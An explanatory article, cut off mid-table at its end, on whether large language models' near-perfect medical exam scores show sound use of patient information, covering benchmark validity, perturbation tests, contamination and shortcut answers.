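# Medical Exam Scores and the Use of Patient Information by Large Language Models

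## Medical exam scores and the work of decision support

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt; some also take images. Researchers and companies test them on questions from the exams that medical graduates must pass to become doctors, and the best models now answer more than 95% correctly. Doctors and patients also use LLMs for advice about real cases. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), a news article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools in their practice. OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, had 1.12 million verified US clinicians among its users by September 2026. They sent it over 40 million queries in 30 days, according to company figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner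 to bring precision oncology AI*.

Clinical decision support is software that advises a clinician or patient about diagnosis, tests, treatment or urgency in a particular case. A pharmacy system that warns of a dangerous drug combination is an old and simple form of it. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, define it as the analysis of patient-specific data to give clinicians evidence-based recommendations. "Patient-specific" is the important part of that definition. Anyone can find the standard treatment for pneumonia in a textbook, but decision support concerns whether a particular patient should have it, given their kidney function and other medicines.

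### How a model answers an exam question

An LLM has no contact with the patient. Its prompt contains whatever someone typed or pasted about the case, and in an exam the prompt is the only source of information about the particular patient. The model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given the prompt and the reply so far, and adds one of the likely ones. Its general medical knowledge comes from its training text and, in some clinical tools, from articles that a search step adds to the prompt. Many recent models also write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

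Most headline scores come from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions that Jin, Pan and colleagues collected from real and mock medical board exams for *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). The 12,723 English questions follow the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Some ask for a single fact, while others give a vignette, a short written patient case, and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test. Each question has one keyed (correct) answer. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four options.

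One example concerns a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He and his girlfriend always use condoms, but he had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no sores on his penis. His urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The options for the cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium, and the answer key lists chlamydia.

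To score a model, a tester sends it the vignette, the question and the options, usually with an instruction to reply with one letter. A script compares that letter with the key, and accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions. Blind guessing among four options would give about 25%. This method, called exact match, does not measure how the model reached its answer. A model that worked carefully through the urine findings gets the same mark as one that produced only the letter "A", and a sensible reply that more information is needed counts as an error.

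The format of a model's answers can also affect its score. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) lists Command R+ at 2.65%, far below chance, and notes that the model had trouble giving its answer in the required format. The low score probably has more to do with formatting than with medical knowledge.

### Scores in 2026

The best method that Jin and colleagues tried in 2020 scored 36.7% on MedQA's English questions. A press release from OpenEvidence (2023) reported scores of 59% for ChatGPT, 86% for Google's Med-PaLM 2 and above 90% for the company's own system. Vals AI tested 95 models on MedQA and stopped adding new ones after April 2026 because the scores had saturated. OpenAI's o1 led with 96.52%, followed by GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.37%. No newer model had beaten o1, which dates from 2024, and the test was no longer useful for distinguishing between strong models.

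The newest results are higher. OpenEvidence tested its research model Darwin on 660 MedQA questions, and it answered all of them correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. In the same comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. The first and last models differed by about six questions.

MedQA has been public since 2020, so some of this success could come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. But contamination probably doesn't explain all of it, judging by a study from Japan. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (Liu, Okuhara and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 2025 on the Japanese national medical exams of 2019 and 2025, 793 questions in all, with web search disabled. Overall accuracy ranged from 95.6% for Grok-4 to 97.2% for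 Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 just over 96%. The Japanese health ministry released the 2025 questions and answers after the stated end of all four models' training data, yet each model still answered between 384 and 386 of that exam's 400 questions correctly. On the 300-point non-essential part of the 2025 exam, where the pass mark was 221, the average student scored about 230 and the models about 290.

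Three of the four models did significantly worse on questions with images. All four did somewhat worse on clinical questions (94.2% to 97.0%) than on general ones (97.6% to 99.0%), although only Grok-4's gap was statistically significant. A physician and a medical student reviewed the wrong answers that came with an explanation. They attributed 32 to misread images, often with left and right confused, and 31 to picking more options than the question allowed. In the remaining 15, the model failed to choose the most appropriate action in a complicated case. Fifteen errors across four models is a small number, but these questions are the closest to what a doctor would want advice about. Liu and colleagues think their results probably overestimate the models, because exam questions have predefined answers and little ambiguity.

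### General models against clinical tools

In a study published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues tested whether AI tools built for clinicians outperform general chatbots. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which search medical literature or reference material to help with their answers, with three general models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

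The first part of the study used 500 MedQA questions. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, in which graders mark each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. The third used 100 queries that clinicians had typed into a GPT system at NYU Langone hospital during routine care. Twelve physicians rated the replies to these queries from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced each reply. The exam and HealthBench figures below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the physicians' ratings come from the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026).

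| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (mean rating, 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

The general models scored higher than the clinical tools on all three tests, and each of the 12 physicians ranked them higher. However, the gaps in exam scores are a poor guide to the size of the gaps in physician ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 trailed Gemini by 7.2 percentage points on MedQA and led OpenEvidence by only 0.6, yet the physicians rated Claude's answers to real queries close to Gemini's and well above OpenEvidence's.

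The study drew heavy criticism. One peer reviewer objected that, in the first draft, an OpenAI model graded another OpenAI model on an OpenAI benchmark. In response, the researchers added the real queries and a grading panel of three models from different companies. The reviewers also pointed out that the researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools by hand in a browser but had queried the general models through programming interfaces with different hidden settings.

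Timing is a further problem, because the published exam comparison seems to set general models from 2026 against clinical tools from the previous autumn. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the study's first version, reported the same MedQA scores for the two clinical tools as the published version, from sessions in September and November 2025. OpenEvidence, which had advertised a perfect score on USMLE questions, called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests.

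A second study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), soon found the opposite. It used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialties. The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, against −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. None of the authors works for OpenEvidence, but the company generated and sent out the surveys and, as Spichak reports, paid the physicians.

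In both studies, the questions came from users of one side's product (a GPT system at NYU Langone in one, OpenEvidence in the other), and that side won. When Feng and colleagues switched to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. Most of the general models in the second study were also newer, so the two results may not strictly contradict each other. Still, the choice of questions seems to strongly affect which system doctors prefer, even when all the questions are real.

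### An exam item and a request from care

In the vignette about the man with painful urination, someone has already done most of the clinical work. The man mentioned his trip to Cancun only when asked about travel, so a clinician had to think to ask. Someone also ordered the urine tests and wrote down the results that matter.

Almost every detail in the text also helps the reader choose between the options or makes a wrong one more plausible. White blood cells with a negative culture suggest an organism that does not grow in an ordinary urine culture, which fits chlamydia but also tuberculosis, one of the wrong options. Unprotected sex fits syphilis too, but the absence of sores makes it less likely. The mother's rheumatoid arthritis makes lupus, another autoimmune disease, slightly more tempting. The model only has to pick the right answer from the four options listed below the text.

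One of the tests in MedHELM, a collection of medical evaluations by Bedi and colleagues, includes this request: "Summarize this patient's asthma care plan including diagnostic testing and treatments." They class this as decision support because a clinician needs those facts to decide on diagnosis and treatment. The model gets a patient record, with no answer options and nothing marking which lines are relevant to the asthma. Such a record can cover years of visits, many of them for unrelated reasons such as a bad knee or a flu shot. An inhaler that one doctor stopped may still be on the medication list, and a breathing test from another hospital may be missing.

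Bedi and colleagues describe real records as full of ambiguities, inconsistencies and specialist shorthand. Some of the patient histories in their tests were too long for the memory of the local hardware they used to try smaller models. Only about 5% of evaluations of LLMs in health care use data from real records, according to a review they cite.

Their list of clinical tasks gives a rough idea of how much of the work an exam samples. It has 121 entries, and 29 clinicians reviewed a draft of it. Thirty of the tasks belong to clinical decision support, in four groups:

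| Group | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting diagnostic decisions | 10 | Generate follow-up questions; track laboratory trends over time |
| Planning treatments | 6 | Check for drug interactions; screen for contraindications |
| Predicting risks and outcomes | 10 | Predict deterioration; judge readiness for discharge |
| Providing clinical knowledge support | 4 | Apply guidelines; answer medical knowledge questions |

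Bedi and colleagues place MedQA in the last group and match it to only one of the 30 tasks on the list, answering medical knowledge questions. This undercounts what MedQA tests, because a good vignette also requires a test-taker to recognise a disease pattern and interpret laboratory results, which are separate tasks on the list. But a finished case with four options hardly tests whether someone can ask the next question, follow a result over months or judge whether a patient can safely go home.

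The nine models that Bedi and colleagues tested, all from 2024 and early 2025, averaged between 0.63 and 0.77 on decision support, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did better at writing clinical notes, with averages of 0.74 to 0.85. These averages combine several kinds of score, so 0.77 does not mean that 77% of answers were correct. Current models would very likely do better, but researchers in the field were already reporting MedQA scores of around 99% at the time.

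Does a score above 95% on exam questions show that a model bases its answers on the facts of the particular patient? This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is taken to measure. For the man with painful urination, the model would have to choose chlamydia because of the unprotected sex, the white blood cells and the negative culture, and not because of something else in the question or the options. A doctor who asks about a real patient has no answer key and needs to know whether the model's advice is based on that patient's facts.

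## What sound use of a patient's information requires

One MedQA item is handy for working out what it means to base an answer on the patient's facts, because anyone can check it with a calculator. A 35-year-old man becomes short of breath after a 10-hour flight. His pulse is 124 beats per minute and his blood oxygen saturation is 90%, which is low. He weighs 50 kg. His doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and start intravenous heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. According to the item, heparin spreads through a volume of 60 mL per kilogram of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL. The test-taker has to find the loading dose, the large first dose that brings the drug up to its target level:

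60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units

*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) prints the item with five options. Three of the wrong ones match errors in the calculation. Leaving out the weight gives 30 units, leaving out the target concentration gives 3,000, and dividing by 0.5 instead of multiplying gives 6,000. The fourth wrong option is that nobody can calculate the dose without knowing the drug's bioavailability, the share that reaches the bloodstream. This is wrong because all of a drug given directly into a vein reaches the bloodstream. The item is a pharmacology exercise, not a guide to dosing real patients.

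### Four requirements

Sound use of a patient's information first requires invariance, which means keeping the same answer when only irrelevant details change. If the man's flight had lasted 6 hours, or if he had come by train, his dose would still be 1,500 units. Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on the question. The flight does not affect the dose, but it supports the suspicion of an embolism because sitting still for hours raises the risk of clots. Testers who edit a case therefore have to judge relevance each time, preferably with a clinician's help.

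A model must also change its answer when a decisive detail changes. This is sensitivity to evidence, as distinct from the sensitivity of a diagnostic test, which is the share of sick people the test detects. If the patient's weight changes to 100 kg, the calculation becomes 60 × 100 × 0.5, and the answer has to become 3,000 units. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, produced this edit when Deb Purkayastha and colleagues asked it for a small change that would make 3,000 correct. A model that stuck to 1,500 would give the heavier man half of what he needs. The new answer must also be correct, since a jump to 6,000 would be a change too.

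The third requirement is finding the relevant facts unprompted. The exam item gives the man's weight once, in a short paragraph, and nothing contradicts it. A hospital record might contain four weights from different years and a paramedic's guess from that morning, and the model would have to pick out the most recent reliable weight without anyone pointing to it. It would also have to find facts that the doctor didn't think to mention. If the man had a bleeding stomach ulcer last week, or a dangerous reaction to heparin two years ago, that matters more than the arithmetic, even if the doctor only asked about the dose.

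The fourth requirement is recognising when facts are missing. If nobody has recorded any weight for the man, the dose can't be calculated, and a sound reply would give the rule (30 units per kilogram) and ask how much he weighs. The exam item doesn't test this, even though one of its options is that the dose "cannot be calculated", because that option names the wrong fact as missing. A model can also fail by asking too often. One that always asked for more information before answering would pass every test with a missing fact but would be of no use to a doctor in a hurry.

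Medical knowledge is separate from all four. In the heparin case, it means knowing that a loading dose is a volume multiplied by a concentration and that the volume grows with body weight. These facts hold for every patient, so a model could explain them perfectly and still use an old weight. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), ten LLMs scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on guideline knowledge but 0.182 to 0.447 on scenarios with real laboratory data.

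A case from the Spanish residency exam illustrates such a failure. A 47-year-old man with severe short-sightedness, who had cataract surgery two years ago, has suddenly and painlessly lost the sight in one eye. The answer is a detached retina. Liu and Kolachalama (2026), in *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks*, gave the case to seven Qwen 2.5 models of very different sizes. Several of the wrong replies attributed the loss of sight to an infection after the surgery. Some of these treated the two-year-old operation as recent, and others took no account of the short-sightedness, a major risk factor for a detached retina. The models may well have been able to describe both diseases, but in these replies they chose the one that did not fit this patient.

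Accuracy is different again, because it counts only correct answers to one version of each case. A model earns the same point whether it reaches 1,500 units by doing the calculation, by remembering the item from its training data or by a lucky guess. A model could also handle the man's details properly and still get every answer wrong. For example, if it wrongly halved every result, it would still double the dose when the weight doubled and would still ignore the flight.

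### A predictive cue and a sound reason

A model can also respond to a real fact about the patient in a way that would be dangerous to act on. The best-known example predates LLMs. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that used hospital data to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that those at high risk could be admitted and the others treated at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program, which produced rules that people could read, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

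Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous. Patients with both conditions died less often than others in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent similar patients home without the care that had lowered the death rate.

Ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. The test patients had gone through the same hospitals as the training patients, so the asthma rule helped predict their deaths too. Caruana and colleagues write that the neural networks had certainly learned the same pattern, and that the team knew several ways to remove it. The project still rejected the networks because the team worried that nobody could tell what else they had learned. It chose logistic regression, a simpler method whose weights people can read and correct. Logistic regression was much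 less accurate on one dataset, scoring 0.77 against the networks' 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the pneumonia patients, the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also assigned a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) says such a model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Asthma is a good cue for an insurer estimating how many patients will die under the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what will happen if that care is withheld.

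The pneumonia model responded consistently to asthma, but consistency alone isn't enough to count as sensitivity to evidence. A decisive detail has to move the answer in the direction that medicine supports for the decision at hand, and a correlation with good outcomes in the data doesn't by itself justify a decision. Exam questions can also contain predictive cues, including some unrelated to the patient, such as the length of the correct option.

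### Measuring it with pairs of cases

An exam gives one result per case, which is too little to measure invariance or sensitivity. For that, testers need perturbations, which are controlled changes to a case that test whether the answer changes when it should and stays the same otherwise. Suppose a tester takes 100 cases and writes two extra versions of each. One changes an irrelevant detail, such as the length of the flight. The other changes a decisive detail, such as the weight, and has a new correct answer. The results below are invented.

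| Invented results, out of 100 cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original | 90 | 90 |
| Correct on the original and after the irrelevant change | 87 | 68 |
| Correct on the original and after the decisive change | 83 | 31 |
| Correct on all three versions | 81 | 22 |

The two models would tie on an ordinary exam, with 90 correct answers each. After an irrelevant change, model A gets 3 of those 90 questions wrong and model B gets 22 wrong. After a decisive change, model A finds the new answer in 83 of the 90 cases and model B in 31. A doctor whose patient differs a little from the textbook case would be much better off with model A, but the exam scores in the first row don't show this difference.

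A test needs both kinds of change. A model that always kept its first answer would look perfectly stable after irrelevant changes but would fail every decisive one. A model that switched answers whenever the text looked different would sometimes reach the right answer after a decisive change, but would fail when only the flight time changed. The table counts only cases in which the original answer was correct, because a model that repeats a wrong answer is consistent but doesn't help the patient.

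Many researchers report a simpler measure, the share of answers that change after an edit that should make no difference. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) found that LLMs changed 8.3% to 31.7% of their diagnoses when researchers added repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text to diagnostic cases. A program that the researchers built around the models reduced the rates to between 1.1% and 3.8%, so this kind of instability may be partly fixable without training a new model.

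Other researchers report only how far accuracy falls, and this can hide most of what happened. Here is another invented set of 100 cases, before and after an irrelevant edit:

| Invented results, out of 100 cases | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 65 | 15 |
| Wrong before the edit | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. McNemar's test, a standard significance test for paired results, compares the 15 cases that went from right to wrong with the 10 that went from wrong to right, and gives a p-value of about 0.42. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could fairly report that the edit made no clear difference. Yet it seems that at least 25 patients got a different answer because of a detail that should not have mattered. The true number could be higher, because a model that switches from one wrong option to another changes its answer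 without changing its score.

But the edit may not have caused all 25 changes. LLMs usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the changed answers may have come from chance. A tester can check this by sending the unedited cases twice. If 12 of 100 answers differ between two runs of identical text (again an invented number), then about 12 of the 25 changes could be expected without any edit, and the tester can't tell which ones they are.

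Only that excess shows whether the edit matters, but the other 12 are also a problem for a doctor. If a model recommends 1,500 units for a man in the morning and 3,000 in the afternoon from the same text, it is not using his weight reliably.

### From a score to a claim about competence

Most headline scores come without any paired cases, so people who cite them as evidence of clinical ability rely on a longer argument. Its premises are roughly these:

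1. The exam items require the patient's facts, so a model cannot do well without using them.
2. The model has not seen the items or their answers before.
3. Success on the items carries over to unselected cases, the ones that turn up at a hospital without an examiner having chosen and tidied them.
4. A given score means the same thing for a model as it does for a human.

Whether such an argument holds is a question of construct validity. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychologists of the 1950s, who needed to know whether their questionnaires measured things nobody can observe directly. One of the paper's examples is a widely used questionnaire for depression. Researchers can test its criterion validity by comparing its scores with psychiatrists' diagnoses, and its content validity by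 checking whether its questions cover all the main symptoms. They can also examine whether differences in scores come from depression rather than from something else, which is construct validity in the original, narrower sense. Later theorists treated all three as evidence for a single judgement about what a score means.

Accuracy on real patients would be an obvious criterion for medical exams. Few people who build tests for LLMs collect such evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on LLM benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, according to a summary in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026).

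The first two premises are doubtful but could be true. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of contamination but concluded that standard multiple-choice scores still do not reliably reflect competence. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest models could reconstruct one exam question in four from its answer options alone, but they did just as well on the questions they could not reconstruct.

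#### Does a score mean the same for a model?

A medical graduate who passes a licensing exam has also spent years on hospital wards under supervision. Exam boards can follow graduates into their careers, and Alaa and colleagues cite research comparing licensing scores with later professional success. The exam can leave many skills untested, such as asking a follow-up question or noticing that a patient's weight is missing, because people who know enough medicine to pass have usually had to practise those skills too. An LLM has had no such training, so even if it scores highly, its other abilities might be quite different from a graduate's.

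García-Hidalgo and colleagues looked for signs of such a difference in the Spanish exams of January 2026, which decide who gets specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They gave 839 questions to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with two prompts, for a total of 12 setups. The best setup answered 94.8% correctly. For 828 of the questions, the researchers could compare the share of human candidates who answered correctly with the share of setups that did.

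If an exam measured the same ability in people and models, questions that are hard for people should mostly be hard for models. The researchers compared the two difficulty rankings and found a Spearman's correlation of 0.40, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical orders. On 147 questions, fewer than half of the candidates who answered were right, but all 12 setups were. On every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at least half of the setups were also right.

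A simulation by García-Hidalgo and colleagues suggests that the models' high scores do not fully explain the low correlation. All 12 setups answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, so those questions cannot be ranked by how hard they were for the models. The simulation assumed that people and models found the same questions hard and that the models were uniformly better. Even though the simulated models also got most questions right every time, the correlation was 0.63, and only about 51 questions were hard for people and perfect for the models. The high scores do explain why no questions were easy for people and hard for models, since the simulation produced none either.

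So the models were probably not just stronger versions of the human candidates. One possible reason is that many questions are hard for people because they depend on obscure facts, which an LLM has probably learned from its vast training text. But this evidence is fairly indirect, and the 12 setups came from only two companies and each ran once. When the models were wrong, they chose the most popular wrong option about as often as one would expect from the human candidates' choices, so their mistakes did not seem especially unusual. The different order of difficulty is a reason not to assume that a model with a top candidate's score has a top candidate's other skills, but it doesn't show that models ignore the patient.

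#### Does success carry over to real cases?

Alaa and colleagues tested the third premise with records from a large academic medical centre. They took MedQA questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each to ten real progress notes in which a doctor's assessment and plan mentioned that drug or diagnosis. They calculated how often a model was right about a real case when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. If exam success carried over perfectly, this figure would be close to 1. It ranged from 0.29 for GPT-4 to 0.56 for Llama 3, with five medical models from a public leaderboard in between.

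They conclude that a correct exam answer does little to predict accuracy on the matching real cases, because these figures are not much higher than each model's accuracy on all the real cases (0.28 for GPT-4 and 0.48 for Llama 3). But this comparison somewhat understates the link, because the overall accuracy includes the cases whose exam question the model got right. A better comparison is with the cases whose exam question it got wrong. The published averages allow a rough estimate of accuracy on those cases, if the averages all cover the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy is still only slightly higher after a correct exam answer than after a wrong one (0.29 against about 0.26). The gap is large for PMY MedLlama, one of the medical models (0.45 against about 0.1).

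The study is more useful for showing how such a check could work than for settling the matter. The models are now old, and GPT-4 often gave no answer to the real notes. The notes also came without answer options, which alone makes them harder. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that two cases with the same diagnosis can look very different, too. Their other finding, that the real notes contained far more medical concepts than the exam vignettes, is easier to accept. It meant that a model had to sort through much more to find the relevant facts.

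Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, took a broader view. They collected 702 evaluations of 85 LLMs from 168 published studies of clinical tasks and checked whether the models that did better on MedQA also did better in those studies. The average Spearman correlation was 0.59, higher than for any other benchmark they examined. It varied a lot with the kind of task:

| Clinical task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
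|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

The last row is the closest to finding relevant facts in a record, and MedQA scores correlated only weakly with performance there. The strongest correlation is based on only five tasks. A typical task compared only three or four models, so any single correlation is uncertain. More than 40% of the benchmark scores were missing and had to be estimated.

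With a correlation of 0.59, MedQA scores still help predict performance on the clinical task. Kim and Yoon also report Kendall's tau, which compares models two at a time. Its value of 0.52 means that the model with the higher MedQA score did better on the clinical task in about three pairs out of four. A hospital choosing between two models of that period would have done much better by checking their exam scores than by choosing at random.

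It is less clear what the correlation is evidence of. Two thirds of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves multiple-choice tests, and some used questions from board exams. This may not have inflated the result much, since the correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice evaluations and 0.55 for those in which people rated the answers. A bigger problem is that scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, predicted clinical results almost as well as MedQA scores did, with a correlation of 0.54. Math word problems do not measure the ability to treat patients, so a correlation of this size is not enough to show that MedQA does.

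Both tests probably measure, in part, how capable a model is in general. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of general benchmark results and found that the usual statistical methods extract one dominant factor, which appears to represent model size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so almost any two tests will correlate across a group of small and large models. It is therefore hard to tell from a correlation whether an exam measures the use of patient information in particular.

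The correlation also only concerns rankings. The models could rank in the same order on the exam and in the clinic, and all still be too unreliable for clinical use. The ranking was informative partly because the models were so different, from small open models to GPT-4o. The systems of 2026 mostly differ by a few questions on MedQA, so ranking them by exam score is much less informative.

Better exams could close only part of the gap between exam results and real use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, separate assumptions about the task from assumptions about the outcome. Task assumptions concern what the model reads and how the conversation goes, such as whether a doctor or a patient wrote the question. Researchers can test these with better cases or real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what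 people then do with the advice, and no benchmark can show whether they hold. The four requirements of sound use belong with the task assumptions, so test designers could supply the evidence about them that most exam results lack.

#### What exams are good for

Exams can be useful for screening models even if a pass does not prove competence. Qiao Jin, a medical AI researcher (not the Jin who led the work on MedQA), compares LLMs to medical students, who must pass the licensing exam before they can prove themselves in the clinic. On this view, multiple-choice questions are a quick and cheap way to screen models before more expensive, harder tests, and the field will need new questions once the current sets are too easy. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes exam benchmarks as an early signal that is increasingly seen as insufficient for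 judging whether a model is ready for the clinic. The position paper *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* takes the stricter view that benchmarks should help find promising models but never justify putting one into use.

This defence seems right that knowledge is necessary. Real requests don't supply the formula for a loading dose, and a model that hasn't learned it will get the dose wrong even if it reads the patient's weight correctly. A poor score is therefore a good reason to reject a model, unless the cause is just a formatting problem. A score of 95% justifies further testing, first with the 100 kg patient and then with the patient whose weight isn't recorded.

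## Correct answers that do not depend on the patient's evidence

A medical student could probably answer the question about the man with painful urination without looking at his test results. Of the four options, chlamydia is by far the most common cause of this complaint in a 27-year-old, and a student who knew only that would answer correctly. A model could do the same, and it would have given the same answer if the man's urine had been normal.

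### Ways to be right without the evidence

The simplest way for a model to answer correctly without using the patient's evidence is to have memorised the answer. Its training data may have included the question about the man who travelled to Cancun, along with the answer. The model can then recognise the text without interpreting the findings. Testers check for this by writing new questions, or by giving a model part of an old question and seeing whether it can reproduce the rest. They can also change a decisive fact, because a model relying on memory will tend to repeat the old answer.

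A model can also answer from base rates, the frequencies of diseases among patients of a certain kind. Doctors rightly use base rates all the time, but a model that uses nothing else will miss every patient who has the rarer disease. To check whether a model is doing this, a tester can delete the patient's findings and see whether the answer stays the same, or assemble cases in which the uncommon cause is right as often as the common one.

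A model can get some answers right through associations between words. Long flights appear in so many exam questions about pulmonary embolism that "10-hour flight" is almost enough to identify the diagnosis. Researchers call a cue a shortcut when it predicts the right answer on a test without being a sound reason for it. The flight is a borderline case because it is also a real risk factor. If a tester kept the flight but changed the fever, the cough and the scan to clearly indicate pneumonia, a model that relies on the association would still answer embolism.

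Finally, a model can answer a multiple-choice question by elimination. If a patient has had pain on urination for three days, the model can reject lupus, which rarely starts that way, and syphilis, which usually causes a sore. It may then choose a diagnosis it would never have suggested without the options. Testers can measure how much the model relies on the options by leaving them out, replacing the wrong ones or removing the correct one.

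### What is known about contamination

Outsiders usually can't search the training data of a commercial model, so most of the evidence on contamination is indirect. One approach is to check whether test questions are on the web. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study with 298 radiology questions, checked some of them and found several online word for word or nearly so. Those questions could therefore have been in the models' training data, but this doesn't show that they were, or that the models retained the answers.

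The *Peer Review File* for Vishwanath and colleagues' comparison of general models with clinical tools records the same suspicion about MedQA. One reviewer objected that the first draft had no check for contamination and no unpublished questions. The researchers conceded that the models might have trained on MedQA, but replied that the 100 hospital queries they had added were never public and that the general models beat the clinical tools on those too.

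The five systems tested on both the hospital queries and MedQA ranked in the same order on each. This is good evidence that contamination did not produce the ranking. It is much weaker evidence that contamination did not raise the scores, because the order would also stay the same if every system had gained four points from remembered questions. A second reviewer pointed out that newer models have had more chances to train on public tests, so a comparison of old and new systems partly measures how recent they are.

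A rough calculation shows how much memory could matter. Suppose a model would get 90% of new questions right, and remembers the answers to 30% of an exam (both numbers are invented). Its expected score is:

0.30 × 100% + 0.70 × 90% = 93%

Three points is a lot compared with the gaps between the best models, since the top three on Vals AI's list were within 0.15 points of each other. But most of the 93% would come from questions the model could answer without contamination, so contamination is a bigger problem for rankings than for the claim that models know a lot of medicine.

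Memory of particular questions probably explains only a small part of the models' MedQA scores. Their high scores on the new Japanese exam and the little evidence of contamination found in the Polish exams are consistent with this, although neither result measures contamination in MedQA directly.

However, new questions rule out only memorization. Their writers still describe typical patients in familiar phrases and supply a list of options, so a model could do well on a new exam through base rates, associations and elimination.

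### Image questions without the image

The most direct way to find out whether a model needs a piece of evidence is to remove it. A team at Microsoft Research did this in 2025 with questions that include a medical image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash, because a tester can remove an image without rewriting the text. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) announced the study's publication in Nature Medicine in June 2026 and called the models "not ready". The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

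The questions came from JAMA (1,141) and the New England Journal of Medicine, or NEJM (743). The team first tested each model on the questions with and without the image, then repeated this with 175 NEJM questions that, according to clinicians, nobody could answer properly without the image. Each of these 175 questions had five options, so random guessing would average 20%.

| Accuracy (%) with image → without | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM, image needed |
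|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
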